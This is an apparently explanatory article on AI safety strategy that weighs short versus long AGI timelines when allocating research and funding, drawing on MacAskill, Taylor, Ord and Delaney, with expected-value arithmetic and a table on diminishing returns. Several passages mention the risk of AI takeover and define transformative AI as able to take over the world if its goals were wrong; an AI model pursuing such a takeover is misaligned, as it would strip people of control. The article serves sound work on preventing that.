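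MacAskill and Taylor also consider how good the future would be if humans kept control. They compare scenarios in which AI research is fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. Taylor estimates that a future without an AI takeover is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, partly because very fast progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power. MacAskill puts the difference at 54%. If the two scenarios were equally likely, work aimed at the 2027 scenario would therefore have to reduce takeover risk by 29% or 54% more to do as much good as work aimed at the 2035 one. Both concede that they might have picked a different date as best on another day, so the exact percentages mean little.

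They tentatively conclude that experienced people who can start immediately should focus on the earlier dates when trying to prevent a takeover. Funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend billions of dollars well in a year or two. People trying to improve the world that follows, for example by preventing AI-assisted coups, should focus on dates closer to 2045.

Even the latest of these dates is 27 years before Ng's range begins. A longer wait would strengthen the case for letting resources and knowledge grow, but it would weaken any plan that depends on which companies or countries lead in AI.

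#### Work that helps in both cases

One simple policy is to prepare for a short timeline now and switch to the long one if AGI doesn't arrive. This makes sense for work that people can do equally well later, but a funder who postpones training people or building institutions for fifteen years can't recover the lost time.

Some work aimed at one case also helps in the other. In the earlier example with a multiplier of two, work aimed at the long case came out ahead, 0.7 to 0.6. If work aimed at the short case is also a quarter as useful in the long case as work designed for it, its total rises to 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.25, or 0.775, which is more than 0.7. Present-day safety research could help in the long case by training people who later move on to other problems.

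Theory might help on a short timeline too. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand unfinished research programmes to capable AI systems, which would otherwise have to rely more on their own judgement about what to study. This only works if people can check the results and the programmes are heading in a useful direction, because AI systems could also waste time on a mistaken theory.

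#### Planning for a broad range

In March 2026, Ord argued in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* for planning around a wide spread of dates. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI powerful enough to take over the world if its goals were wrong and to double the pace of science and technology. His median date for it was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years, or roughly 2029 to 2126, which includes Ng's whole range.

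With a spread that wide, slow projects can keep most of their value. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have if there were no risk of being late. He acknowledges that quick work has another advantage this estimate leaves out, because AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later. Even so, he guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should choose it about half the time.

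Ord wants governments and universities to do more to prepare for AGI arriving early, but he suspects that people who already work on AI safety may be betting too heavily on an early arrival.

#### Diminishing returns

If every hour of work had the same value, then under the rule all the money would go to whichever case had the larger weight. In practice, the first few researchers on a problem usually achieve more than the same number added later. A simple way to represent this is to assume that each doubling of effort on a case adds the same value. The best division then gives each case a share proportional to its weight.

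| Chance of a short timeline | Multiplier | Weights, short and long | Share for the short case without diminishing returns | Share with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 0.9 and 0.7 | 100% | 56% |
| 30% | 2 | 0.6 and 0.7 | 0% | 46% |
| 5% | 3 | 0.15 and 0.95 | 0% | 14% |

Changing the multiplier from three to two now moves ten percentage points of the budget instead of all of it. This is reassuring because nobody can estimate the multiplier accurately. The last row shows that even someone who gives a short timeline only a 5% chance should spend about a seventh of the budget on that case.

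These shares apply to the whole field. Each researcher should work on the case that has too few people, allowing for their own skills. Suppose the ideal share for the short case is 56% but 80% of researchers already work on it. Under the same assumption, the next researcher would do about three times as much good on the long case, even though the short case has the larger weight. Researchers therefore need to know how the field currently divides its effort. Delaney suggests in *What timelines to act on* that somebody should analyse this.
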